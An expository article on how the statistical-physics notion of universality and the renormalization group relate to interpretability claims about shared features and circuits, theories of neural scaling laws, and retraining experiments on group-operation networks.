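# Universality from statistical physics in interpretability and scaling-law research

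## Universality in statistical physics and the AI claims that share the name

In statistical physics, universality means that a system's large-scale behaviour does not depend on its microscopic details. For example, a fluid and a magnet consist of different particles under different forces, yet near a certain temperature both follow a power law with the same exponent. Researchers who study artificial neural networks use the word for two claims of their own. The first, from interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks), is that separately trained networks develop the same features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them into a computation. The second claim is that the causes of neural scaling laws do not depend on most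 details of the network. These laws are the power laws by which a network's loss, or prediction error, falls as its size, data or training compute grows. Only some of this work uses the mathematics of statistical physics as well as the word.

### Critical points and critical exponents

When water boils in an open pan, liquid turns to vapour with a sudden drop in density. Under higher pressure, water boils at a higher temperature, and the liquid and its vapour differ less. At the critical point, a specific pressure and temperature, the difference disappears. Physicists call a transition continuous when the quantity that distinguishes the two phases shrinks gradually to zero in this way instead of jumping. A uniaxial magnet, a crystal whose atomic magnets tend to point one way or the other along a single axis, also has a continuous transition, because its magnetization falls gradually to zero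 as it warms towards its critical temperature.

Just below the critical temperature T_c, the density difference in the fluid and the magnetization in the magnet both vary as (T_c − T)^β, where β is called a critical exponent. With β near 0.326, halving the distance to T_c shrinks either quantity by about 20 per cent. T_c and the constant in front of the power law differ from one material to the next, but the exponent does not. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, a review of theory and experiment, lists fluid measurements of 0.324 and 0.327 and a uniaxial-magnet measurement of 0.325, each with an uncertainty of 0.002, against a theoretical estimate of 0.3265. But another fluid experiment in the same list gave 0.341, with an equally small quoted error.

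The theoretical figure comes from the Ising model, a lattice of "spins" that each take the value +1 or −1 and have lower energy when neighbouring spins match. For a magnet, the two values represent the two directions along the axis; for a fluid, they represent whether a molecule is present at a site. Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, computed two other exponents of the three-dimensional model to very high precision. The first, ν = 0.62997, governs how the correlation length of the spins grows near T_c, and the second, η = 0.03630, governs how correlations fall off with distance at T_c. The standard relation β = ν(1 + η)/2 then gives 0.3264.

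Some details do change the exponent, including a system's dimension and symmetry. The Ising value in two dimensions is exactly 1/8, and C. H. Back and colleagues measured 0.13 ± 0.02 in a single atomic layer of iron on tungsten. *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017) recounts the experiment and states the theoretical requirement: "Not another number close to 0.125, but exactly 0.125!" If the spins of a three-dimensional magnet can point anywhere in a plane, instead of only up or down, β rises to about 0.349. A loose measurement would miss this small shift, so physicists need precise exponents before they can say that two systems behave alike for the same reason.

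### Block spins and the renormalization group

Why should the exponent ignore so much? The explanation began with Leo Kadanoff in 1966. In his own later account, *Theories of Matter* (2010), he takes a square of 81 Ising spins, cuts it into nine blocks of nine, and gives each block a single new spin that points the way most of its members do. The new lattice has a spacing three times as large. Measured in units of that spacing it looks like an Ising model again, but with changed parameters. If t is the distance from the critical temperature and h the external magnetic field, a blocking that enlarges the spacing by a factor ℓ gives

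t′ = ℓ^(y_t) t and h′ = ℓ^(y_h) h.

Kadanoff could argue for the form of these equations but could not calculate the powers y_t and y_h. Kenneth Wilson supplied a way to do so in the early 1970s, the renormalization group (RG). *In memory of Leo P. Kadanoff* (Wegner, 2016) credits Kadanoff's block spins with laying the basis for it. The method is to average out the finest detail, rescale the system to its original spacing, record how the parameters have changed, and repeat.

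There are generally many parameters, because averaging creates interactions that the original model lacked, such as couplings between distant spins or among four spins at once. Each round of the procedure moves the system to a new point in the space of all such parameters. A fixed point is a set of parameters that the procedure leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies every independent perturbation by ℓ^y, where y depends on the perturbation. Physicists call a perturbation relevant if it grows (y is positive) and irrelevant if it shrinks (y is negative).

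For the three-dimensional Ising fixed point, *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* quotes simulation estimates of y_t = 1.588 and y_h = 2.482, and about −0.83 for the slowest-decaying irrelevant perturbation. With blocks three spins wide, each round therefore multiplies the temperature deviation by about 5.7 and the leading irrelevant detail by about 0.4. After five rounds, the temperature deviation has grown about 6,000-fold, while the irrelevant detail has shrunk to a hundredth. Because irrelevant details shrink in this way, a fluid and a magnet can start with very different parameters and end up alike.

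The exponent β follows from the same numbers. Blocking leaves the total free energy unchanged but cuts the number of sites by a factor of ℓ^d in d dimensions. Since magnetization is the response of the free energy to the field h, it obeys M(t) = ℓ^(y_h − d) M(ℓ^(y_t) t). Setting ℓ^(y_t)|t| = 1 makes M proportional to |t|^((d − y_h)/y_t). In three dimensions this gives β = (3 − 2.482)/1.588 = 0.326, without using any details of the lattice, the molecules or the strength of the forces.

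In one dimension anyone can carry out the procedure exactly. Take a chain of Ising spins with coupling K, the interaction strength divided by temperature (in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1), and sum over every second spin. A middle spin s₂ between neighbours s₁ and s₃ contributes the factor e^(K s₂(s₁ + s₃)). Summing over s₂ = ±1 gives 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree and 2 if they disagree. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ reproduces both cases, up to a constant factor, if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, which is the same as

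tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

If K starts at 1, it falls to about 0.66 after one round, 0.35 after two and 0.11 after three. Since tanh K is less than 1 at any temperature above zero, repeated squaring always drives it toward zero, and K with it. The only fixed points are K = 0, where the spins don't interact, and infinite K, which means zero temperature. The chain therefore has no phase transition above zero temperature, as Ernst Ising found by direct calculation in his 1924 thesis.

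*Easy bootstrap for the 3D Ising model* (2023) explains that between one and four dimensions, a nontrivial fixed point governs the critical behaviour and the exponents depend on the dimension. Above four, fluctuations average out and a simple theory with β = 1/2 suffices. All the systems that flow to one fixed point make up a universality class and share its critical exponents. A system's class depends on the dimension of space, the symmetry of the spins and the range of the forces. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) notes that the argument that Ising models on different lattices share exponents assumes they all flow to the same fixed point. For real materials, the support comes from measurements and numerical work like those above.

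So a physicist who asserts universality is committed to quite a lot, and the commitments give three tests for the AI claims:

- There is a defined scale, and a coarse-graining step that leads from one scale to the next.
- Different systems share a number, and it agrees within errors small enough to exclude the alternatives.
- An account exists of which details do not matter, and it also identifies the ones that do.

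A strong resemblance between two systems may be important without passing any of them.

### The universality hypothesis in interpretability

In 1971, Robert Griffiths and Kadanoff formulated what physicists now call the universality hypothesis. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the same name to a claim about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This is the last of the essay's three claims, all of which it describes as speculative. The first two are that features are the basic units of a network and that weights join them into circuits. These claims also hold that researchers can rigorously study both features and circuits.

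Olah and colleagues argue from biology, modeling their three claims on those that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong. They ask the reader to imagine a world in which every species had cells with different organelles and proteins, or an unrelated anatomy, and whether anyone there would study cells in general, or the anatomy of more than a few important animals. If universality held in its strongest form, they suggest, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and find its entries in one model after another. The essay doesn't mention phase transitions, critical exponents or renormalization, and shares only the everyday sense of "universality" with Kadanoff.

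Its evidence comes from two kinds of feature in image-recognition networks. Curve detectors respond to curved edges at a particular orientation, and a family of them covers every orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine patterns on one side of their field of view and coarse ones on the other, which helps a network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues show both kinds in four networks with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also report that some low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of the usual ImageNet.

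"Zoom In" rightly calls this evidence anecdotal. Its seven arguments that a curve detector really detects curves come from close study of one network, InceptionV1. For the other networks, the essay gives examples but doesn't count how often the features fail to appear. It also explains why earlier statistical comparisons of networks don't settle the matter. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would fire on many of the same images and so correlate strongly, though they are different features. According to the essay, a proper demonstration would characterize several features, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

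Unlike universality in physics, the claim involves no coarse-graining step and no shared number. It does begin to identify which details don't matter, since the detectors still appeared when the architecture and training images changed. But the examples are low-level visual features, the most favourable case. Researchers already accepted that the first layer of a vision network learns a standard set of edge-like filters, and Olah and colleagues leave open whether features like curve detectors are typical or exceptional.

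They do not present the idea as new, and they credit earlier work on "convergent learning", a term from a 2015 paper by Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues that asked whether different networks learn the same representations. A second prominent AI claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of reality. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) traces it to the same convergent-learning research, but Huh, Cheung and colleagues, who introduced it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), describe different origins. They named it after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. They compare it to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that science is converging on truth, and to the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which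 all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. They cite neither *Zoom In* nor the 2015 paper, though they and *Zoom In* both cite two later studies that measure how similar networks' representations are. They do not appeal to renormalization either. The two best-known convergence claims in AI therefore do not draw on statistical physics, and other researchers have to establish any link to it.

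### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth came much closer to the physics in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong. He proposed that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure carry nearly all the information that is useful to someone across the room. Wentworth also claimed that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and that a wide variety of minds and learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones.

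He backed the claim about distance with a result he called the telephone theorem, after the children's game of whispered messages. The theorem considers a system inside a series of nested shells, each of which screens off everything within it from everything beyond. Information about the centre can only stay the same or shrink from shell to shell, so very far out, the only information left is what each shell passes on perfectly to the next. In the one-dimensional Ising model, the correlation between two spins r sites apart is (tanh K)^r, so at any temperature above zero, information about a spin vanishes with distance. In the three-dimensional Ising model below its critical temperature, information about the direction of magnetization survives at any distance.

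Wentworth's theorem is related to renormalization because both discard detail that has no effect at long range. But the theorem has no rescaling step, so the system never returns to a form that can be compared with its earlier self. As a result, there is no flow to a fixed point and no exponent for two systems to share. The theorem does offer a notion of distance and a reason why detail disappears, which is more than *Zoom In* offers.

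The main published critique, *Natural Abstractions* (2023) by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, concerns the gap between the theorems and the hypothesis. The theorems describe information in the world in an infinite limit, whereas people form concepts of things at modest distances. The theorems also do not prove the claim that matters most for AI, that different learners will pick out the same summaries. A network might track details that a distant observer would lose, or encode the same information in a form no person would recognize. Chan, Lang and Jenner also criticized the programme for running few experiments. This seems the right thing to focus on, because whether learners converge is an empirical question, and the theorems can at most make one answer more plausible.

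Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, hope for universality partly because it would let them apply findings from one model to others. Understanding a single circuit can take months, and companies replace their models often. Olah and colleagues say that circuits research would continue even if universality failed, but that researchers would then have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year." They also allow for a middle case, in which some lessons carry over and researchers must relearn others for each model.

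The other hope, Wentworth's, is to locate human concepts inside an AI. If a network's internal summary of, say, human wellbeing matched the one people use, developers might find it and direct the system towards it instead of defining wellbeing from scratch. Agreement among networks would not be enough for this, since they could share concepts that people lack. High-low frequency detectors are a mild example. They appeared in all four networks that Olah and colleagues displayed, but the researchers had not expected such a feature and at first could not tell what it was for.

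## Mathematical theory: renormalization and models of scaling laws

Two lines of work apply the renormalization group directly to neural networks. One treats a network's layers as coarse-graining steps, and the other tracks how the size of a signal changes from layer to layer. Neither predicts how loss falls as a network grows. Most theories that do predict this start from the statistics of the training data, and only one of those discussed below uses renormalization.

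### Layers as coarse-graining steps

*An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) uses restricted Boltzmann machines, which are networks with a layer of visible units v that hold the data (one unit per pixel, say) and a layer of hidden units h. Each joint configuration of v and h has an energy E(v, h) and a probability proportional to e^(−E). Researchers can stack these machines so that the hidden units of one supply the data for the next.

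Kadanoff had devised an approximate method, variational renormalization, that looks similar. It couples the original spins v to a smaller set of coarse-grained spins h through an adjustable function T(v, h). If H(v) is the energy function of the original spins, summing over them gives the energy function H′ of the coarse-grained ones:

e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v, h) − H(v)).

Mehta and Schwab set T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h). Kadanoff's sum over v then becomes Σ_v e^(−E(v, h)), which is proportional to the machine's probability for h. The hidden units therefore have exactly the same energy function as the coarse-grained spins in Kadanoff's method. For the one-dimensional Ising chain, they drew a stack in which each layer holds every second spin of the layer below and the coupling follows the tanh rule.

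Henry Lin and Max Tegmark objected in 2016 that a coarse-graining step can preserve the free energy, a single number, without preserving the probability distribution of the data, and constructed an example. In *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* (2016), Schwab and Mehta agreed about the free energy but replied that their mapping uses a stronger condition, Σ_h e^(T(v, h)) = 1 for every v, which leaves the distribution of the data v unchanged. Lin and Tegmark's example violates this condition. Schwab and Mehta also admitted that a typo in their 2014 paper had presented the two conditions as equivalent.

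The final version of *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), by Lin, Tegmark and David Rolnick, contains a broader criticism. Renormalization makes sense only once someone has chosen which large-scale quantities to keep. For example, someone predicting whether a liquid will burn a finger needs to know little more than its temperature. Renormalization thus resembles supervised learning, where a label defines what matters, whereas a Boltzmann machine learns from unlabelled data.

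Schwab and Mehta's reply answers the counterexample, but the broader criticism seems right. The algebra holds for any energy function E, including that of an untrained machine. Even the stronger condition only requires the machine to reproduce the data's distribution, and a flexible enough machine could do that with hidden units that track short-range detail. The mapping shows that a network can carry out renormalization, but not that training leads it to do so.

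### Universality classes of activation functions

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, applied the idea of a universality class to activation functions, the nonlinear functions that units apply to their summed inputs. In a deep network with random initial weights, a signal usually grows or shrinks exponentially with depth. At criticality, a particular setting of the spread of the initial weights and biases, it does neither. What it does instead depends on the class:

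- **Scale-invariant class.** This includes ReLU, which passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The mean squared signal K stays constant with depth.
- **K\* = 0 class.** This includes tanh and sine. K shrinks towards zero as a power of depth.
- **Half-stable classes.** SWISH and GELU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, have a nonzero fixed value of K that attracts signals from one side and repels them on the other.

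Some functions, such as the sigmoid, have no critical setting at all.

Activation functions in the same class share an exponent but can differ in the constant in front, just as a fluid and a magnet can. When K is small, a critical tanh layer turns K into about K − 2K², and a critical sine layer turns it into about K − K². After ℓ layers, K is therefore close to 1/(2ℓ) for tanh and 1/ℓ for sine. Depth corresponds to scale in the physics, and the theory identifies which details of the activation function matter. The physics does carry over here, and it helps researchers choose initial weights that let deep networks train. But the theory describes signals in very wide networks at the start of training, so it has no bearing on whether trained networks learn the same features.

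### Data manifolds and the exponent 4/d

Theories of scaling laws have to explain why the exponent depends on the data only in some cases. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) separates these cases from the rest. Suppose a network has a fixed number of parameters and far more training examples than parameters. Its outputs differ from their unlimited-data values only by small random fluctuations, whose variance is proportional to 1/D for D examples. If the loss is smooth, its excess over the unlimited-data value is proportional to that variance, so it falls as D^(−1). A similar argument for very wide networks gives an excess proportional to 1/width. Bahri and colleagues call this variance-limited scaling.

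Measured exponents were close to 1 across several datasets, two kinds of architecture and two loss functions. This is the closest result in scaling-law theory to an exponent that does not depend on such details. However, this value follows from the existence of a smooth limit and does not require a fixed point. It applies when a network is already close to the best loss that its fixed resource allows.

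Large networks usually operate in what Bahri and colleagues call the resolution-limited regime, where the exponent does depend on the data. Sharma and Kaplan had already derived this exponent for model size in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020). They assume that a network maps its inputs onto a surface, or manifold, whose intrinsic dimension d is far smaller than the number of raw inputs. The network uses its N parameters to divide the manifold into about N cells and fits a simple function in each.

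Cells of side s number about s^(−d), so s is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a constant in each cell, its error there is proportional to s, and its squared error to s². ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, which leave an error proportional to s² and a squared error proportional to s⁴. Hence

L ∝ N^(−4/d).

The same exponent holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, after subtracting the irreducible part that comes from unpredictable randomness in the data. At d = 8 the exponent is 0.5, so halving the reducible loss takes four times as many parameters. At d = 40 the exponent is 0.1, and halving the loss takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as many. Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to data. The typical distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent is again proportional to 1/d.

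To test the prediction, Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks whose outputs depended on 2 to 19 inputs. They fitted the exponent α from students of different sizes, and estimated d separately from the distances between neighbouring activation vectors in a student's last hidden layer. They found that 4/α was close to d. In a harder test, they added the outputs of two teachers that used separate inputs, one with a measured dimension of about 3 and the other about 5. A student can learn the two parts separately, so the larger dimension alone should set the exponent. The fitted exponent matched this expectation, even though the measured dimension of the combined data was roughly the sum of the two.

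Real data gave weaker support. For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 4/α matched d quite well, although overfitting made the exponent hard to measure. Three other image datasets showed less clear power laws. Bahri and colleagues varied the amount of data and likewise describe the relationship on standard datasets as "less clear" than in the teacher-student case.

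For language, the published exponent of 0.076 implies d ≈ 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. (Language-model exponents were still in dispute in 2026.) The result doesn't contradict the theory, because 4/d is a lower bound on α, and α can be higher if the target function has special structure. But a bound is much less useful than a prediction here, since halving the reducible loss would take about 6 million times the parameters at an exponent of 4/90, against about 9,000 times at 0.076. The measurement is also doubtful, because the estimator becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions.

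Bahri and colleagues' other experiments support the idea that the inputs matter more than the task. Merging the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image dataset into fewer, broader ones left the exponent unchanged, whereas adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it strongly. The architecture also had some effect, since the exponent rose with network width up to a point.

### Power-law spectra and discrete skills

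The intrinsic dimension is hard to measure, but the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix can take its place. This matrix records how the input variables vary together, and its eigenvalues give the variance along each independent direction. In many natural datasets, the i-th largest eigenvalue falls roughly as i^(−(1+α)). If a model captures the n directions with the most variance, the variance it misses is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, which is proportional to n^(−α). Bahri and colleagues connected this picture to the manifold one by showing that α is generally proportional to 1/d for very wide networks and smooth functions.

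Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, built a model in which they could calculate the loss for any amount of data and any model size. Each data point has M hidden variables, whose variances follow the power law above, and its label is a random weighted sum of all of them. The learner sees only N random mixtures of these variables, called random features, and fits a linear regression to T examples. A penalty on large weights, tuned for the best result, limits overfitting. The simulated loss closely follows

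L = L₀(1/N + 1/T)^α.

When α = 1 and N = T, doubling both N and T halves the loss. Doubling N alone cuts it by only a quarter, and even an unlimited N could at most halve it, because the term 1/T remains. This is the plateau researchers see when a language model runs short of data or parameters. Growing N and T at the same rate works best in this model because the learner can learn about one more direction from each new example, and it needs one more parameter to represent that direction.

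Maloney and colleagues found approximate power laws in the covariance spectra of both CIFAR-10 images and Wikipedia text. A raw CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 input values, so its spectrum can have at most 3,072 eigenvalues. Passing the images through a random ReLU layer extended the power law, while a linear layer did not. On this account, nonlinearity gives a network more useful directions than the raw inputs provide. The power law in the loss should still fail once N or T approaches M, the number of hidden variables, which is unknown for natural text.

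The exponent in this model comes directly from the data, and unstructured random data produce no scaling law. Maloney and colleagues accordingly list "a lack of universality" across types of data among their main results. They also suggest that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws, since their random features reproduce the curves without it. This is plausible for the shape of the curves but less so for the exponent, because Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scale noticeably better than random ones, and Maloney and colleagues saw α drop slightly after a ReLU layer. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) studies how such exponents change as data pass through random nonlinear layers.

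Other theories replace continuous directions with separate items of knowledge. In Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), each example contains one item, and the learner gets it right if it has met that item before. Suppose the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)). After D examples, the learner has met most items more frequent than 1/D, or those up to about k = D^(1/(1+a)). The error is the total frequency of the remaining items, which is proportional to D^(−a/(1+a)). *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) points out that the error falls exponentially instead if all items are equally common. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied similar reasoning to skills, or "quanta", that a network learns in order of how often it needs them. If each quantum takes the same number of parameters, the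 loss falls with model size N as N^(−a). They confirmed this prediction on toy datasets. They also used a language model's gradients to sort its behaviour into skills, and tentatively found frequencies that fit the measured exponent. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes a single model that yields Hutter's exponent in one limit and manifold-style approximation in another. An exponent of 0.076 fits both a 53-dimensional manifold and quanta whose frequencies fall as k^(−1.076), so a loss curve alone can't show which account is right.

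### Renormalizing a learning curve

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, average out fine detail and rescale what remains, which none of the scaling-law models above does. They start from an infinitely wide network trained with random noise. Its outputs form a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. They split this function into independent patterns, or modes. Mode k has variance λ_k, proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and the squared size of the target function in that mode is proportional to k^(−(1+β)).

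After training on P examples, the network reproduces a fraction λ_k/(λ_k + κ/P) of the target in mode k, where κ is the strength of the regularization, which holds the network back from fitting its data closely. It therefore learns most of each mode up to about

k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α))

and little of those beyond. The high modes, which have too little variance to learn, play the part of microscopic detail.

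Each round of renormalization averages over the modes between Λ/ℓ and Λ, where Λ is the highest mode and ℓ is slightly more than 1. It then multiplies the remaining mode numbers by ℓ, so the highest is again Λ, and rescales the function's amplitude to keep the variance term in its original form. In the simplest case, β = 1 + α, this rescaling multiplies P/κ by ℓ^(1+α). The rounds continue until only learnable modes remain.

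For an infinitely wide network with squared-error loss, the modes stay independent and the procedure is easy. Finite width or a different loss function adds interactions between modes, which Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent by a term in the fourth power of the error, with a small strength U. This interaction is relevant because it grows with each round. In a magnet, universality arises because irrelevant details shrink over many rounds, whereas here it arises because more data leave fewer unlearnable modes to remove, so the interaction has fewer rounds in which to grow. Networks with different values of U therefore behave increasingly like the same Gaussian process, the theory's fixed point, as P increases.

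The interaction has a scaling interval, from 2β − 1 to 2β, instead of the usual single scaling dimension, which is the power y in the growth factor ℓ^y. A single dimension fails here because the modes are discrete and the interaction couples them in matched pairs, whatever their distance from one another. Some of the interaction's effects lose a factor of ℓ when two modes coincide, and others do not. The interaction is certainly relevant if the whole interval is positive and certainly irrelevant if the whole interval is negative.

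At the fixed point, the loss has one part from systematic error, which falls as P^(−β/(1+α)), and another from random variation between trained networks, which falls as P^(−α/(1+α)). In the simulations, α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, so the exponents are 0.25 and about 0.17. The slowest-decaying correction from the interaction has an exponent of about 0.33, so relative to the main term it shrinks only as P^(−1/6), and a million times more data reduces this ratio tenfold. Peraza Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may therefore stay well away from the universal limit.

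The exponent depends on regularization as well as on the data, as a comparison with Maloney and colleagues' model shows. Their labels correspond to β = α, for which the renormalized theory gives a systematic error with exponent α/(1+α), while their model gives α (1/2 and 1, respectively, at α = 1). Maloney and colleagues retune the regularization for each amount of data, so the learner learns roughly T directions from T examples. With κ fixed, it learns only roughly P^(1/(1+α)) modes from P examples.

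In simulations with U = 0.05, the renormalized theory predicted the error in each mode better than either the plain Gaussian process or a first-order correction to it. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also used the theory to adjust κ and U in a system with 500 examples so that its errors matched those of a system with 1,000. Both tests satisfy the theory's assumptions of weak nonlinearity and strong regularization, under which it does not distinguish training error from test error. The theory has not yet been compared with real networks.

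Of the theories here that predict a loss, this one comes closest to meeting the three tests from physics. It has a defined scale with a coarse-graining step, and a way to sort details into relevant and irrelevant. But networks share an exponent only if their data and targets have the same α and β, and the theory takes both numbers as given. It also predicts only errors, not which features or circuits a network forms. In 2026, Greenspan and colleagues proposed a "scale-aware" interpretability that would apply ideas from renormalization to the internals of trained networks. This is a research proposal, and its success will depend largely on whether anyone can define a coarse-graining step for features.

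## Experiments that retrain networks and compare what they learn

Researchers can test the universality hypothesis directly by training the same kind of network several times from different random starting weights and comparing what the networks learn. Because it is hard to find out what a network has learned, the most detailed tests use small networks and tasks from group theory, where researchers can work out the algorithm from the weights. Researchers have disagreed about what the algorithm is even in these cases.

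### Group operations and representation matrices

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements to get an element of the set. One element leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, in which 10 + 3 = 1. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another, called S5, in which combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

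Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to take two elements, a and b, and output their combination, ab. The algorithm they proposed uses representations in the mathematical sense. Such a representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g, so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements. Every finite group has a limited number of irreducible representations, which are the building blocks of all the others. The algorithm has three steps:

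1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply the result by the matrix of c's inverse and take the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which appears when c = ab.

On a 12-hour clock, hour k can stand for a rotation by 30k degrees, and the trace of a rotation matrix is twice the cosine of its angle. To add 10 and 3, the network multiplies the matrices for 300 and 90 degrees, which gives a rotation of 390 degrees, equivalent to 30. It then rotates back by the angle of each candidate answer and takes the trace, which is 2 for the correct answer, 1, and 1.73 for its neighbours, 12 and 2. A second representation, which turns by 150 degrees per hour, also gives 2 for the correct answer but −1.73 for those neighbours. Adding the two traces gives 4 for the correct answer and at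 most 2 for any other. Using several representations at once can therefore help a network separate the correct answer from the rest, in this case by increasing its lead from 0.27 to 2.

Chughtai and colleagues studied one network in depth, with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons trained on S5. The network gives each of the 120 possible answers a score, called a logit. The traces of two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in these logits. These were the "sign" representation, which is +1 for reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest, and the "standard" representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. Seven neurons handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard one, and two never fired. Keeping only the two traces lowered the network's loss by 70 per cent, and removing them made the network perform worse than random guessing.

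They then trained a plain one-hidden-layer network and a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on each of seven groups, using four random seeds per combination. They also trained the plain network on S5 with 50 seeds. By their measures, every network used the same algorithm, but the representations varied from seed to seed. On S5, networks most often learned two representations, usually sign and standard. Some learned more, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the plain networks, although they had more parameters.

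Chughtai and colleagues distinguished two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that networks share underlying principles, but the features and circuits that implement them in each network are somewhat arbitrary. They concluded that their results supported the weak version and counted against the strong one.

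A later proof helps to explain the variation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer and a squaring activation function, trained on every pair of group elements. While the network's outputs are small, training almost surely drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. In groups where the order of combination doesn't matter, such as the hours of a clock, this is the representation that starts out strongest in the neuron, and random initial weights make all the nontrivial ones equally likely. Two wide networks will therefore differ neuron by neuron but contain nearly the same mix of representations. Random detail averages out, as in a large physical system, but the proof uses no coarse-graining and yields no exponent. *Sequential Group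 Composition* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to products of more than two elements.

Which representations networks learn most often may depend on the set-up. In experiments on S4, the reorderings of four objects, He and colleagues found that neurons learned larger representations more often, whereas Chughtai and colleagues' networks never learned the largest representation of S5.

### The dispute over cosets

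Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on S5 and S6, the reorderings of six objects, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024) and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, and combining all its members with one fixed element gives a coset. For example, the reorderings that send object 1 to place 5 form a coset of the subgroup that leaves object 1 in place. Stander and colleagues found that most neurons received only a few distinct input values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

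One neuron helps test whether the combined reordering sends object 1 to place 5. This happens if the first reordering sends object 1 to some place j and the second moves whatever is in place j to place 5. The first reordering contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input, depending on where it sends object 1. The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which place's contents it moves to place 5. The contributions cancel exactly when the two places are the same. The neuron fires when their sum is positive, which means object 1 has not gone to place 5. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires when the sum is negative. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and place, identify any reordering in S5 without multiplying matrices.

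Across 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 on S6, more than 99.2 per cent of neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and most showed almost no variation within a coset. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Stander and colleagues rejected the earlier explanation that the networks multiply matrices, because they found no evidence of this except in the trivial case of the sign representation.

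The logits can't settle this dispute because both explanations predict the pattern behind the 84.8 per cent. In S5, the trace of a reordering's standard matrix equals the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. Step 3 of the matrix algorithm therefore ranks each candidate c by how many objects ab and c send to the same place, and the coset tests add up to the same count.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, partly reconciled the two. In all the networks they examined, each neuron both used a single irreducible representation and had inputs concentrated on cosets. Together, these properties reveal a more specific structure. The matrices of the standard representation shuffle five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each neuron uses a pair of these vectors. A complete circuit needs a neuron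 for every ordered pair, or 25 in all.

This explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation of S5 much more often than the other representation that uses 4 × 4 matrices. For that other representation, the smallest suitable set has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons. The size of the smallest set, unlike the dimension, correctly ranks all the representations of S5 by how often networks learned them.

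Wu and colleagues also tested each explanation by using it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network, with less computation than checking all 14,400 pairs of inputs. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of 100 networks but nothing useful for about half. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them. A failed guarantee doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because the method makes pessimistic assumptions wherever the explanation leaves something unspecified. But in many of the failures, Wu and colleagues could see that the network did depart from their description. Their work settles most of the disagreement about individual neurons, but not how the neurons combine in roughly half the networks.

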